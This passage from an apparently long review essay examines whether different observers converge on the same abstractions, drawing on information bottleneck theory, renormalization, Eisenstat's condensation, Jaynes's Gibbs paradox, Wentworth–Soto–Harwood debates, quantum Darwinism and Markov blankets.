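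With two bits, the network used one to track the field's vertical component and the other to track the sum of the vertical and horizontal components, instead of separating the two as a textbook would. The method found the right field, but it did not identify a preferred pair of axes for describing it. A critic could compare this with the gear example, where one mind tracks temperature and rotational speed separately and another tracks mixtures of the two.

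*Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory* (Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020) explains why this kind of compression works. Renormalization theory has its own notion of relevance, which applies to operators. These are quantities, such as magnetisation or energy, that can be computed from the local variables. The most relevant operators are those whose correlations fade most slowly with distance. The scaling dimension, Δ, measures how quickly they fade.

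Gordon and colleagues place the block, the buffer and the environment one after another along a cylinder. At the critical temperature, a buffer of length L_B on a cylinder of circumference L multiplies the correlation carried by an operator by

e^(−2πΔ·L_B/L)

For the two-dimensional Ising model, Δ is 1/8 for the magnetisation and 1 for the energy, so a buffer as long as the circumference leaves 46% of the magnetisation's correlation but only 0.2% of the energy's. With a longer buffer, the magnetisation accounts for almost all the information the environment contains about the block. Gordon and colleagues prove that, in the limit of a long buffer, the best summary depends on the block only through its most relevant operator, which here is the magnetisation of the ring of atoms at the block's edge. The summary stays constant until β reaches a threshold, then starts to track that magnetisation.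 For a buffer as long as the circumference, the threshold is about 1/0.46², or 4.8. When Gordon and colleagues solved the bottleneck equations numerically for a cylinder three atoms around, the threshold closely matched their prediction.

This answers the critics much better than the Telephone theorem does, because that theorem doesn't determine how many numbers survive over long distances. Here physicists can identify the surviving quantity from theory, and it is a single number they already used. Many materials with different microscopic details also share the same relevant operators near a critical point, so observers studying different materials could arrive at the same summary.

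### The buffer, the block and the size limit

The buffer is there because a block shares much short-range detail with its immediate neighbours, and the method is supposed to discard it. The buffer's thickness therefore determines what counts as short-range. Gordon and colleagues make the buffer infinitely thick in their theory, but Koch-Janusz and Ringel did not look beyond a window three times as wide as the block.

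A thicker buffer can change which variable is best. Suppose each site in a row has two bits, P and Q. The correlation between the P bits of sites n steps apart is 0.8ⁿ, and the correlation between their Q bits is 0.25 × 0.98ⁿ. An observer who can keep only one bit to predict a site n steps away should keep P for distances up to six steps and Q for longer ones. Once the buffer is well past that point, thickening it no longer changes the answer, so taking it to infinity is a reasonable convention in physics. But an observer who only needs to predict sites three steps away has no reason to adopt that convention, because P is the better bit at that distance.

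The best summary also depends on the shape of the block. Koch-Janusz and Ringel compared three one-bit summaries of a long row of magnetic atoms with surroundings on both sides. By their approximate measure, copying one of the end atoms gives twice as much information about the surroundings as a vote between the two ends. A majority vote of the whole row gives less and less information as the row gets longer, approaching zero. In a 2 × 2 block every atom is at the edge, so a vote of all four makes sense, but in a 6 × 6 block the network's summary came to depend mainly on the atoms along the boundary. The block's average magnetisation, which seems the natural summary, is therefore best only for some blocks.

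Copying the left end of the row is exactly as good as copying the right end, but the two ends may share almost no information, as in the row of 20 bits before its ends were wired together. Two observers could therefore apply the same rule to the same block, with the same buffer, and get summaries that have almost nothing in common. If they could keep two bits instead of one, both would copy both ends and their summaries would agree.

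That makes the size limit important. Koch-Janusz and Ringel fix the number of bits in advance. When they allowed four bits for a 2 × 2 block, the network copied the four atoms and compressed nothing. The bottleneck uses β instead, and Gordon and colleagues point out that its best summary picks up distinct features at a series of thresholds in β. Observers who choose somewhat different values of β may therefore track the same features if no threshold lies between those values.

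The proof also assumes short-range interactions and a single most relevant operator. Even for systems that meet these conditions, Gordon and colleagues write that relevant features are "only meaningfully defined relative to the task at hand". An observer can use physics to learn what a block reveals about distant places, but a watchmaker repairing a watch needs to know about the gears inside it.

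### Making everything relevant

One way to avoid choosing Y is to include everything in it. If Y is X itself, the two kinds of information in the formula are equal, and it becomes

(1 − β)·I(X; T)

The best summary is a constant when β is below 1 and the whole of X when β is above 1. The formula does not rank either the colour or the shape above the other at any value of β.

Because summaries are used for prediction, one could instead choose the system's whole future as the relevant variable Y. *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2000) connects the bottleneck with the causal states of computational mechanics. If X is the past, Y is the whole future and β grows without limit, the bottleneck keeps exactly the distinctions between causal states. But under Newton's laws each microstate of a gas has its own future, so keeping everything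 relevant to the future means keeping the entire microstate.

Noise rarely lets a summary drop a variable without losing information about the future. In the earlier system of two bits, where A flips with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.5, a summary can drop B and lose nothing. If B's flip probability is 0.499 instead, a summary has to include B to keep all the information, which takes one extra bit and adds only 0.000003 bits about the future. Most real systems resemble the second case. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in machine learning, says that Tishby and colleagues introduced a trade-off because exact minimal summaries are rare.

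The trade-off works well in this example. For any β between 1.56 and 250,000, the best summary contains information about A and none about B. An observer would need a very unusual β to prefer a different summary. As with diffusion between the two triangles, the gap is so wide that the exact choice matters little.

Even then, the formula counts every bit about the future equally, which is also a choice, and for most purposes a bad one. Suppose one feature of a building's state determines whether there will be a fire, which has a probability of 1%, and another determines whether its weathercock will point north or south, which are equally likely. An observer has room to record only one. The weathercock feature provides 1 bit about the future and the fire feature only 0.08 bits, because the observer was already nearly sure that there would be no fire. The formula therefore favours the weathercock,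 unless someone weights each bit about the fire more than twelve times as heavily.

Giving every possible query equal weight doesn't help either. There are 2⁴ = 16 yes-or-no questions about the object with two bits, since each of its four states can have the answer yes or no. Knowing the colour settles four of them: whether the object is red, whether it is blue, and two trivial questions whose answers never vary. Knowing the shape also settles four, and so does knowing the XOR. By symmetry, the three summaries do equally well on the remaining questions, on average, so only unequal weights can make one better than the others. The claim that most minds need to predict similar things is a claim about those weights, and it depends on where an agent's queries come from.

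### Concepts as storage for answers

In his theory of condensation, published in 2025, Sam Eisenstat starts from a list of questions and asks how best to store the answers. Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory using the analogy of an information desk. The desk has notebooks, each tagged with one or more questions. Visitors ask all their questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to minimize the total length of the notebooks fetched, while storage and the clerk's thinking don't count.

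Under these rules, it helps to put shared material in its own notebook. If the notebooks on fluids and animal populations each explained differential equations, the explanation would count twice for someone who asks about both. Putting it in a third notebook with both tags avoids this.

Formally, the answers are random variables X₁, …, Xₙ, which Eisenstat calls the given variables. The notebooks are latent variables, each tagged with the given variables it helps to determine. The latents tagged with each given variable must be enough to reconstruct it. For any set of questions, the total entropy of the latents fetched, counting each only for what it adds to those with wider tags, is never less than the joint entropy of the answers. If the two are equal for every set of questions, the condensation is perfect.

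*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin flip determines the topic, animals or tools. Then each of three words is independently "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. There are three questions, one about the identity of each word. The table shows how many bits each of three ways of storing the answers takes.

| Storage | One word | Two words | All three |
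|---|---|---|---|
| Each word in its own notebook | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Everything in one compressed notebook | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The topic in one notebook, the choice for each word in another | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The third arrangement is perfect. It makes the topic a separate concept, although nobody asked about the topic. The single compressed notebook is just as short in total, but someone who wants one word has to read all of it. The tags also have to be right. If the topic's notebook has tags only for the second and third words, the first word's notebook must also include the topic, and answering a question about the first two words requires reading 4 bits instead of 3.

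Eisenstat proves that perfect condensations of the same given variables agree. In *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, Gillen and Chiang (2026) explain that, for any set of tags, all the latents with at least those tags in one perfect condensation together determine the corresponding latents in the other, and vice versa. A second theorem covers imperfect condensations, in which some information may end up in latents with slightly different tags.

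A condensation is perfect only if one can work out each latent from any single given variable that it is tagged with, just as any one word reveals the topic. This is the redundancy condition again. The latents must also satisfy independence conditions, which correspond to mediation. Gillen and Chiang show that any natural latent gives a condensation with at most twice the error, and that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's. Condensation has the advantage of allowing many concepts of different scope at once. In their example, 36 points form four clusters, which in turn form two groups. One latent gives the centre of each cluster, another the centre of each group, and another the shape that all the clusters share.

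Demski emphasises that a perfect condensation is best no matter how often visitors ask each question, because no other could do better on any set of questions. This partly solves the problem of weights, since the fire and the weathercock would each have a notebook and nobody would have to decide which matters more.

The solution works only when a perfect condensation exists, and Demski notes that some variables don't have even an approximate one. Suppose the questions concern two independent fair coins and their XOR. No two answers share any information, so three separate one-bit notebooks are ideal for visitors with one question. But a visitor who asks all three must read 3 bits, although 2 bits determine all the answers. If a single notebook records both coins, every visitor reads 2 bits. The better arrangement depends on how many visitors ask one question and how many ask all three, so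 the weights matter again.

### Which questions go on the list?

Eisenstat's theorem compares condensations of the same given variables, so agents must already share those variables for it to show that they share anything else. According to Demski, Eisenstat avoided the term "observable variables" because dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame on them. In *Condensation and Relevance*, Demski (2026) suggests that agents might start by agreeing on something like the readings of scientific instruments, and then find that they share many abstract concepts as well. This would be a substantial result, but it would not cover agents with different instruments.

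Changing the questions can remove a concept. In Kirchner's example, suppose visitors ask what the first word is, and whether each of the other two is first or second on its topic's list. The answers still determine all three words, but they are independent of one another. The perfect arrangement now has one notebook for each question. The topic is no longer a separate concept, only part of what the first notebook contains.

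Kirchner encountered the same dependence with real text. He took word positions as the variables and scored features extracted from the internal activity of small language models. On the openings of children's stories, one method's best feature detected "once upon a time there was a", which gives information about every position. On random stretches of text from the web, no method did noticeably better than storing each word separately. Kirchner does not conclude that such text has no shared concepts, because word position was his own choice and he suspects that grammatical units such as phrases would work better. He also did not test the prediction that matters most for natural abstractions, which is that two good condensations of the same text agree.

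The rule for fetching notebooks is another assumption. Demski considers it artificial and asks what would happen if the clerk could use an index to fetch anything. The clerk would then minimize retrieval by storing a separate compressed answer to every possible request, with no shared concepts. If storage counted too, shared notebooks would be worthwhile again, but the best arrangement would depend on how storage was weighted against retrieval. Condensation also leaves out the computation needed to get an answer from the notebooks, which any real mind has to do.

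According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective and prefers to look for what agents have in common without assuming that one way of describing the world is universally correct. Demski replies that the mathematics doesn't yet reflect this preference, because it gives conditions under which a correct set of latents exists. Both can be right, since the latents are correct only for a given list of questions.

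In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat looks for weaker forms of agreement that would cover more systems. One of his examples is a random walk, in which each step goes left or right at random. One observer could summarise the walk by the walker's position halfway through, then halfway through each half, and so on. Another could divide the walk at different times. Their variables don't match one to one, but a few of one observer's variables remove much of the uncertainty about each of the other's. In a walk of 1,000 steps, for example, the position at step 500 has an entropy of about 5.5 bits, which falls to about 2.4 given the positions at steps 490 and 520.

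Eisenstat asks whether something similar holds for the Ising model near its critical temperature, where physicists can choose among many renormalization schemes. No theorem yet establishes this. If it holds, two physicists who use different blocks could translate each other's variables, though only a few at a time and with some error.

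## Do an observer's senses and goals decide which summaries it finds?

In Robertson and Prunkl's example, mixing two gases raises the entropy only for an experimenter who can tell them apart. If half a mole of each gas starts in its own half of a box, the rise is 5.76 joules per kelvin.

*The Gibbs Paradox* (Jaynes, 1992) considers gases that differ in a way nobody can yet detect. The physicist Edwin Jaynes imagined two kinds of argon, A1 and A2, identical except that A2 dissolves in Whifnium, an undiscovered element. Until someone finds Whifnium, chemists who assign no entropy to mixing A1 and A2 will predict every measurement correctly. Afterwards they can build a Whifnium piston, which A2 passes through and A1 pushes against. At 300 kelvin, A1 does 864 joules of work as it expands into the whole box. A second piston, made of another imaginary element that lets only A1 through, provides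 another 864 joules. The total is 300 kelvin times 5.76 joules per kelvin, as thermodynamics predicts. To a chemist who had never heard of Whifnium, the pistons would seem to violate the second law by turning heat entirely into work.

If the gases simply mix, every atom could follow the same path before and after the discovery, so the entropy can't depend on the microstate alone. Jaynes uses the formula S = k ln W, where k is a constant and W measures how many microstates are compatible with the macrovariables that the experimenter observes or controls. Two experimenters with different macrovariables can assign different entropies to the same microstate without either being wrong. Jaynes made the same point in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies* (1965) about a crystal of Rochelle salt, which has one entropy as a function of temperature and pressure, and a different entropy as a function of temperature,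 strain and electric polarisation.

### Knowledge and control

Jaynes says that W measures both the experimenter's ignorance of the microstate and their control over it, but the two can differ. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) gives the example of an observer who thinks a system's heater is equally likely to be on or off. After ten minutes, the entropy of the observer's probability distribution is about halfway between the heated and unheated values, while the system itself has one of those two values.

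Knowledge without control doesn't help an observer extract work either. Bhattacharjee, Ray and Šafránek (2025), in *Work and entropy of mixing in isolated quantum systems*, find that an observer who learns that a gas contains two types of particle assigns it a higher entropy, but can't extract any more work from it if their measurements still can't separate the types. The extractable work depends on which operations are possible, including ones that nobody carries out.

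An observer's senses are not always a reliable guide to those operations. *Mixing indistinguishable systems leads to a quantum Gibbs paradox* (Yadin, Morris and Adesso, 2020) shows that in quantum mechanics, an observer who can't directly distinguish two gases can still extract work by mixing them. For large amounts of gas, this observer can extract as much work as someone who can tell the gases apart.

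Entropy is therefore relative to the variables an experimenter can control. Jaynes lets experimenters choose any macrovariables whose relationships are reproducible, as in the ideal gas law. New variables needn't replace old ones. Chemists who ignore Whifnium can still use pressure, volume and temperature to make correct predictions for every experiment that doesn't involve it. But Jaynes sees no end to the list of possible variables, because A2 might itself turn out to be a mixture, as might its components.

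### Someone who cares about one molecule

In 2024 the alignment researcher Martín Soto argued to Wentworth that natural abstractions depend on goals. Pressure is useful to creatures that care about large-scale patterns, but someone who cared only about the position of one particular molecule would have no use for it.

Wentworth disagreed, arguing that pressure, volume and temperature summarise nearly everything one can predict from a gas's present state about its state some time later, including the molecule's position. He allowed an exception for someone who cares only about the tenth binary digit of that position, which depends on differences of about a millimetre in a box a metre wide. That person can't do better than guess, so they need no summary.

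Soto answered that a pressure reading leaves the molecule equally likely to be anywhere in the box. Pressure and position are independent, so tracking one doesn't help predict the other.

Both were right, by different standards. Pressure, volume and temperature are sufficient because, once an observer knows them, no other ordinary measurement improves the forecast. But volume alone is enough to answer this question, so the smallest sufficient summary leaves out pressure and temperature. This supports Soto's claim that the question affects the summary.

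Wentworth then shifted the argument from goals to senses. He said that observers can't choose which macrostates to track, only what information to discard, because their observations determine which states they can tell apart. Predicting one molecule for long would take measurements far more precise than any ordinary observer can make. An air molecule collides several billion times a second, and each collision multiplies an error in its position by a hundred or more. Even an error much smaller than an atomic nucleus therefore ruins the forecast within about a billionth of a second.

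*maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* compares chaos of this kind to a random yes-or-no function of a million bits. If 50 of the bits are unknown, about 10¹⁵ inputs remain possible, and almost exactly half of them give the answer yes, so knowing the other 999,950 bits is practically useless for predicting the answer. Only unusual functions, such as the total energy of a gas, can still be estimated well when a few inputs are unknown.

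Soto concluded that natural abstractions are relative to an observer's senses, since an observer with different receptors could tell different states apart and might need a different summary. He added that evolved creatures should mostly have goals about things they can perceive, because a goal about undetectable things would not help them. Wentworth agreed with all of this.

### New instruments and unknown goals

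The concession matters because Wentworth hopes to find human concepts inside an AI system and use them to direct its planning. Soto asked what would happen if the system came to care about an obscure molecular pattern and reorganised its concepts around it.

Wentworth answered that some goals reward general intelligence. In his example, the players of a game don't learn how to win until late in the game, so they do well to start by gathering resources and information and building tools that would help with almost any objective. An agent in this position learns many abstractions and can pick up others when it needs them. He argued that humans are like this, so they could understand the AI's molecular concept if they paid attention to it. He thought a dangerously capable AI would be like this too, and would probably already have concepts for the general properties of humans.

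The same reasoning applies to senses. Human eyes can't detect infrared light, but people have built thermal cameras and now use the concept of infrared routinely. Soto restated Wentworth's position as a prediction that agents who keep extending their range in this way will eventually be able to track much the same things, whatever senses and goals they started with. Soto expected some dependence on the starting point to remain and wanted a quantitative argument that it would be small.

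### Two agents on one board

Alfred Harwood, a researcher in agent foundations, criticizes the hypothesis more broadly in *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024). He argues that when minds share abstractions, it is almost entirely because the minds are similar. For example, an agent with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue, and a tarantula won't form the concept of Bulgaria no matter how much it is told about the country.

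Harwood describes a game designed to isolate the effect of goals. An agent sees the whole of a 6 × 6 board of black or white squares, moves a cursor one square at a time and can flip the colour of the square it is on. After a million steps, the agent receives a score and the board resets to a random pattern. An agent with unlimited memory could store a separate rule for each of the 36 squares, but if training penalises long programs, the agent has to group the squares into categories.

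Agent A scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. Agent B scores a point for each white pixel on the outer rim and each black pixel in the 4 × 4 middle. The two agents have the same senses, memory and environment.

| Region | Squares | A wants | B wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half, rim | 10 | black | white |
| Top half, middle | 8 | black | black |
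| Bottom half, rim | 10 | white | white |
| Bottom half, middle | 8 | white | black |

A needs the categories "top" and "bottom", and B needs "rim" and "middle". In either half, 10 of the 18 squares are on the rim, so knowing which half a square is in gives no information about whether it is on the rim. The difference in goals alone has produced two independent summaries.

Wentworth replied in a comment on Harwood's essay that the hypothesis concerns agents with fairly general capabilities, which neither A nor B needs. These agents must share an environment, but they don't need similar senses, constraints or goals. The more their senses differ, the more capable they have to be before they converge. Less capable agents will use different subsets of the natural abstractions, with more overlap if their senses and goals are similar.

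Another reader suggested putting both agents on the same board. A would then have to predict B's moves, which would give it a reason to learn "rim" and "middle". This is a good answer for human concepts, since any AI system that deals with people has to predict them. But "rim" is then natural only because the environment includes an agent that cares about rims.

Wentworth's reply has a limit, which appears when the game is changed to reward generality. Suppose an agent will find out only after training whether it has A's goal or B's. It needs both pairs of categories, which divide the board into the four regions in the table. If the target could instead be any of the 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) patterns of black and white, no grouping of the squares would work for all of them, and the agent would have to treat each square separately. All agents trained this way would converge on the microstate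 rather than on a summary of it.

Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* supports the same conclusion. It repairs an old result by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who claimed that the simplest successful controller of a system must be a model of it. In Wentworth's version, an agent makes observations, stores something in a limited memory and only later learns its task. If the possible tasks are varied enough, the smallest adequate memory holds the agent's whole probability distribution over the system's states. That distribution is compact only if the agent's observations reveal little worth remembering.

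General goals therefore aren't enough to produce compact summaries. The environment also has to make most details useless for nearly every goal, as chaos does in a gas. Harwood's board has no such dynamics, because each square keeps its colour until the agent flips it. The board is therefore a fair counterexample to the claim that agents in any environment will share summaries, but it is weaker evidence about physical systems.

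### What would refute convergence?

Harwood complains that defenders explain away every example of minds with different concepts. He says that if convergence requires similar senses, environments, constraints and goals, the hypothesis is close to the claim that identical systems will have identical abstractions. He half-jokingly offers to take any abstraction and design a mind that lacks it.

Wentworth's version avoids this charge because it keeps only one of the four conditions, the shared environment. He says the hypothesis would be false if capable, general-purpose agents in one environment failed to converge because they had different goals or constraints, or if their abstractions formed a continuum instead of the discrete set he predicts. With the spinning gear, for example, one could train many such agents under different pressures. If some tracked its speed and temperature while others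 tracked weighted sums of the two, with weights scattered over a smooth range, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

Such a test must measure an agent's generality independently of its concepts, for example by its performance on unfamiliar tasks. Otherwise a defender could dismiss any agent with strange concepts as insufficiently general, and Harwood's charge would be correct.

The word "converge" also needs a fixed meaning. One could count it as convergence that humans can learn what a honeybee's dance means, but Harwood objects that this took years of study by people who specifically wanted to understand bees. Being learnable also doesn't make a concept natural, because a general intelligence can learn almost any concept, including the total speed of the molecules that were in the left half of a box last Tuesday.

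Wentworth's better criterion is how much computation an agent needs. He says an agent could avoid natural abstractions by simulating everything at the quantum level, but this would take exponentially more computation. It could also use bad abstractions and make wrong predictions. He argues that an agent has to use natural abstractions to reason correctly with little computation. This substantial claim would explain why nobody uses last Tuesday's speeds, but it still allows an agent's goals to determine which predictions have to be correct.

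Another way to avoid triviality is to measure how fast abstractions change as minds change. Harwood credits Alex Altair with suggesting that a small change in an agent's goals might barely affect its abstractions, while a large change in its abstractions would require exponentially different goals. Soto considers defining natural abstractions as those that serve most observers well on average. Both proposals also require choosing how to measure or weight the space of possible minds.

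Harwood also asks for a selection theorem, a proof that any agent that achieves its goals must use a particular set of abstractions. The theorems about natural latents guarantee only translation between agents' concepts and do not prove that agents converge on the same ones.

### Agreement among systems trained on human data

Agreement among artificial neural networks may not supply the missing evidence. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks with different designs and training data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, an idea they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. In April 2026, Margot Stakenborg, who has a background in physics and its philosophy, offered the more ordinary explanation that the networks agree because they learn from the same human-scale data.

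Image models learn from photographs that people chose to take, with cameras designed for the wavelengths people can see. Language models learn from what people write about the same objects. If both kinds of model represent cars similarly, they may have learned what people notice about cars. Stakenborg adds that the networks share a bias towards simple solutions, and that researchers are more likely to report features they recognise. Agreement between networks is best established for simple features such as edge detectors, which are close to the mathematically optimal way to encode images. The evidence is much weaker for concepts such as "dog".

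A defender could reply that agreement should become more general as training data cover more of the world. Stakenborg doubts this, because human instruments and theories determine what the data contain. Physicists built the Large Hadron Collider partly to look for a particle that their theory predicted, and chose the collider's energy accordingly. Such choices are a problem for the idea that new instruments gradually free observers from their original senses. But instruments can also reveal things their users did not expect. William Herschel discovered infrared light in 1800 when a thermometer beyond the red end of a spectrum warmed up.

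Stakenborg also argues that physics is a patchwork of theories for different scales, which may never merge into a single description. Wentworth's view doesn't require them to merge, because if every capable agent ended up with the same patchwork, its pieces would be a discrete set of natural abstractions.

Shared training data could explain why current networks agree, so their agreement is weak evidence that minds in general converge. The world may also contribute, since photographs of cars resemble one another partly because cars do. Stakenborg accepts that the convergence is real and useful for understanding AI systems, but attributes it to how developers train them, which could change.

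Stakenborg suggests that networks trained only on quantum simulations, cosmological data or protein folding might develop concepts with no human counterpart. Even if they did, Wentworth could reply that they had learned about different environments than humans do. A better test would give capable agents different sensors and goals in the same environment, without human labels or text, and compare the variables they came to use.

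## Does treating the observer as part of the world answer the objection?

Soto and Wentworth agreed that an observer's summaries depend on its senses. A defender of natural abstractions can answer that eyes and thermometers obey the same physical laws as the things they measure, so nothing outside physics determines the choice of variables. An observer treated as a physical system inside the world it describes is called an embedded observer.

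The argument runs as follows:

1. Every observer is a physical system.
2. Physical influences are local, so an observer can sense and act only through whatever reaches its body or instruments.
3. The variables it can measure or change, and the distances over which it can do so, therefore follow from its physical make-up and location.
4. Its queries and expectations come from its goals and memories, which are also physical facts about it.
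5. Physics therefore fixes every input to its summaries.

Wentworth relies on the second premise when he argues that an agent's senses wouldn't normally mix distant patches of space. There are exceptions, such as a program that trades on a stock-market index and receives one number combining the prices of hundreds of companies. But someone first had to collect those prices separately and bring them together, so mixed variables usually depend on local ones.

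If the premises are true, they answer the objection that an observer is free to vary the inputs, but they don't show that all observers have the same inputs. Bats hear frequencies that humans can't, which is a physical fact about both species, and Harwood's two agents needed different categories only because their goals differed. The argument for convergence needs a further premise, that physics gives most observers similar inputs.

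### Facts with many copies

Quantum Darwinism, a research programme led by the physicist Wojciech Zurek, offers the most detailed support for that premise. It explains why observers agree about everyday facts even though quantum theory allows superpositions. People usually examine an object by intercepting some of the light that has bounced off it. Zurek notes in *Quantum Darwinism, Classical Reality, and the Randomness of Quantum Jumps* (2014) that anyone who intercepts a different part of the light from the same page sees the same images.

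Suppose a speck of dust is in a superposition of two places, left and right. A thousand qubits in its surroundings start at 0, and each flips to 1 if the speck is on the right. The result is

a·(left)(000…0) + b·(right)(111…1)

where a and b are amplitudes. An observer who reads any one of the qubits learns where the speck is, and leaves 999 copies for others. To detect the superposition, however, someone would have to measure the speck and all thousand qubits jointly. The speck's position is therefore public in a way that the superposition is not.

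Zurek measures this by counting copies. Let f be the smallest fraction of the environment that supplies all but a fraction δ of the missing information about the object. The redundancy is

R = 1/f

which is 1,000 here, because one qubit in a thousand is enough. Real environments also contain a great deal that never touched the object. Suppose we add 9,000 irrelevant qubits, and observers pick up qubits at random but can recognise the relevant ones. An observer with 22 qubits has a 90% chance of holding at least one copy, so R is about 450 for δ = 0.1. Reducing δ to 0.01 takes 44 qubits and only halves R. *Redundancy of einselected information in quantum Darwinism* (2017) shows that a large redundancy survives this kind of dilution. For scattered light, according to Zurek's review *Emergence of the Classical from within the Quantum Universe* (2021), R is huge and depends only weakly on δ.

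The speck's position is also a natural latent of the thousand copies when observers read them. An observer can learn the position from any copy, and once it is known, reading one copy gives no further information about the others. This would fail if each qubit counted as a separate part, because most qubits are irrelevant and reveal nothing about the position. Irrelevant qubits matter less for Zurek's count, which is the number of separate groups of qubits that contain the answer.

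Fernando Brandão, Marco Piani and Paweł Horodecki strengthened the case for agreement in 2015. They proved that when a small system has an environment of many parts, observers with access to different parts can nearly always learn only about the same property of the system, though they may not all learn it equally well. This holds whatever the interaction between system and environment.

Such agreement doesn't yet give observers shared concepts. Light reflected from a cat carries many copies of information about the position of each visible hair, as well as the cat's position. Quantum Darwinism explains why many observers can learn both, but not why they would ignore the hairs. The cat's position is easier to learn, though, because light from any of the hairs helps to reveal it. An observer who catches only a few hundred photons could work out roughly where the cat is, but not how its fur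 lies.

Public facts also require a suitable environment. *Quantum Theory of the Classical* (2018) points out that an environment can destroy an object's superpositions without keeping readable records, if the environment is already completely random. Similarly, an object inside a furnace at a uniform temperature is invisible, although radiation strikes it constantly. The earlier *Quantum Darwinism* finds that typical random states of an object and its environment store no redundant records. In such a state, an observer would need access to about half of the environment to learn much about the object. Our world contains redundant records because its state is far from typical.

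### Copies in which parts?

To count copies, we have to divide the environment into parts. As with the row of bits earlier, we can keep the first of the thousand qubits and replace each of the others with the XOR of itself and its left neighbour. This changes nothing physical, but the first qubit now contains the only record of the speck's position, the other 999 are always 0, and the redundancy falls from 1,000 to 1.

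The physicist Jess Riedel, a former student of Zurek's, raised this parallel in a response to Chan, Lang and Jenner's review. Riedel works on defining the branches of a quantum state, the terms that each describe a definite course of events, such as the speck being on the left with every record agreeing. One approach is to look for variables that many separate regions of space record. This approach has the same problem of variables as Wentworth's definitions, and Riedel and other researchers solve it the same way, by appealing to spatial locality. Any reversible operation within a single region must leave the branches unchanged, while operations that mix regions may change them. This allows the harmless recodings within patches and excludes the XORs.

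Riedel considers locality about as fundamental a constraint as physics offers. It is a much better starting point than a list of variables chosen by preference, but it is still an assumption. In *The Objective Past of a Quantum Universe* (2013), Riedel, Zurek and Michael Zwolak extend the idea from present facts to past events, which become objective when many observers can find records of them. They rely on "natural subsystems of the Universe" to hold the records. Zurek acknowledges this assumption, and argues in *Quantum Darwinism and Envariance* that the problems of interpreting quantum theory don't arise in a universe without subsystems.

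In *Quantum Darwinism requires an extra-theoretical assumption of encoding redundancy* (2010), Chris Fields objects to a further assumption, that the readings of different instruments are copies of one fact. Observers have access only to the readings of their own instruments. Matching readings suggest that two instruments recorded the same object, but Fields argues that nobody could demonstrate this without destroying the redundancy. The assumption therefore has to come from classical physics. This is a serious objection to deriving the everyday world from quantum theory alone. It is a weaker objection to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which requires the copies to exist but doesn't require observers to prove it.

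### Do regularities or observers come first?

Around 1990, Murray Gell-Mann and James Hartle described embedded observers as part of an attempt to apply quantum theory to the whole universe. They called these observers information gathering and utilizing systems. Examples include humans and bacteria that follow chemical trails. Such a system survives by predicting its surroundings, so evolution should favour systems that track predictable variables. In our world these include the hydrodynamic variables, which follow approximately classical laws. In this account, observers adapt to regularities that already exist. If there is only one set of such regularities, observers should converge on it.

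Rovelli holds that the coupling between two systems fixes the coarse-graining. He suggests that the universe need not have begun in a special state for us to see entropy increase. A sufficiently rich system in an ordinary state will contain some unusual subsystems, coupled to the rest through variables for which entropy was low in the past. He proposes that creatures able to gather and use information exist only in such subsystems. This explains why observers have useful macrovariables, but it gives less reason to expect the same macrovariables everywhere, since different subsystems can have different coarse-grainings.

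Stephen Wolfram, in *Observer Theory*, goes further and gives observers a role in fixing the laws of physics. His starting point is the "ruliad", the combined result of all possible computations. An observer is a part of the ruliad that treats many different outside states as equivalent. A piston, for example, registers a gas's pressure because it moves as a whole, held together by forces much stronger than the impact of any molecule. Wolfram claims that the main laws of twentieth-century physics can be derived from just two features of observers like us, our limited capacity for computation and our belief that we persist through time.

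The claim about limited computation is plausible for a gas, since no observer can calculate every collision. Wolfram's derivations of relativity and quantum mechanics are much more speculative, but if they succeeded, they would change the argument for natural abstractions. He notes that one could record the contents of space with a single coordinate along a line that winds through every point, and asks whether some feature of observers makes them see three dimensions instead. If so, locality would partly reflect the kind of observer we are, and a defender of natural abstractions could no longer use it as an independent fact that all observers share.

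### Where does the observer end?

All these accounts distinguish an observer from its surroundings, but a complete physical description of the world doesn't specify where that boundary lies. A critic can therefore call the argument circular. To find the variables an observer would use, we must first identify the observer, which requires us to have already divided up the world.

Cognitive scientists have had this dispute over Markov blankets. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle says that living systems persist by minimising a quantity that measures, roughly, how badly their internal model fits what they sense. He and others have used Markov blankets to mark the boundaries of such systems. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) argue that this confuses a "Pearl blanket" (named after Judea Pearl), which is a set of variables that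 separates others in a statistical model, with a "Friston blanket", which is a real boundary between an organism and its environment. Finding a Pearl blanket in a model doesn't establish that a Friston blanket exists in the world.

Their main target is a simulation that Friston published in 2013. Particles move through a fluid and exert short-range forces on one another, but a third of them can't influence the others electrochemically. After the particles settle into a clump, the analysis has four steps:

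1. Draw an arrow from one particle to another wherever the first affects the second electrochemically.
2. Find the eight most densely connected particles and call them internal.
3. Find their blanket, which consists of their direct causes, their direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects.
4. Call everything else external.

The blanket particles surround the internal ones, like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues find this unsurprising because the forces are short-range and the particles are densely packed. They also point out that many choices went into the result. Friston could have picked more or fewer than eight internal particles, used a different threshold for drawing arrows, or included the other forces in the simulation.

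The second example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer makes neurons in a patient's spine fire, which moves the leg. A command from the patient's brain can make the same neurons fire, and someone else can move the leg by kicking it. The table shows the blankets that result from two choices of what counts as internal.

| Internal variable | Direct causes | Direct effect | Other causes of that effect |
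|---|---|---|---|
| Brain's command | Patient's intention | Spinal neurons fire | Doctor's hammer |
| Spinal neurons | Brain's command, doctor's hammer | Leg moves | Someone else's kick |

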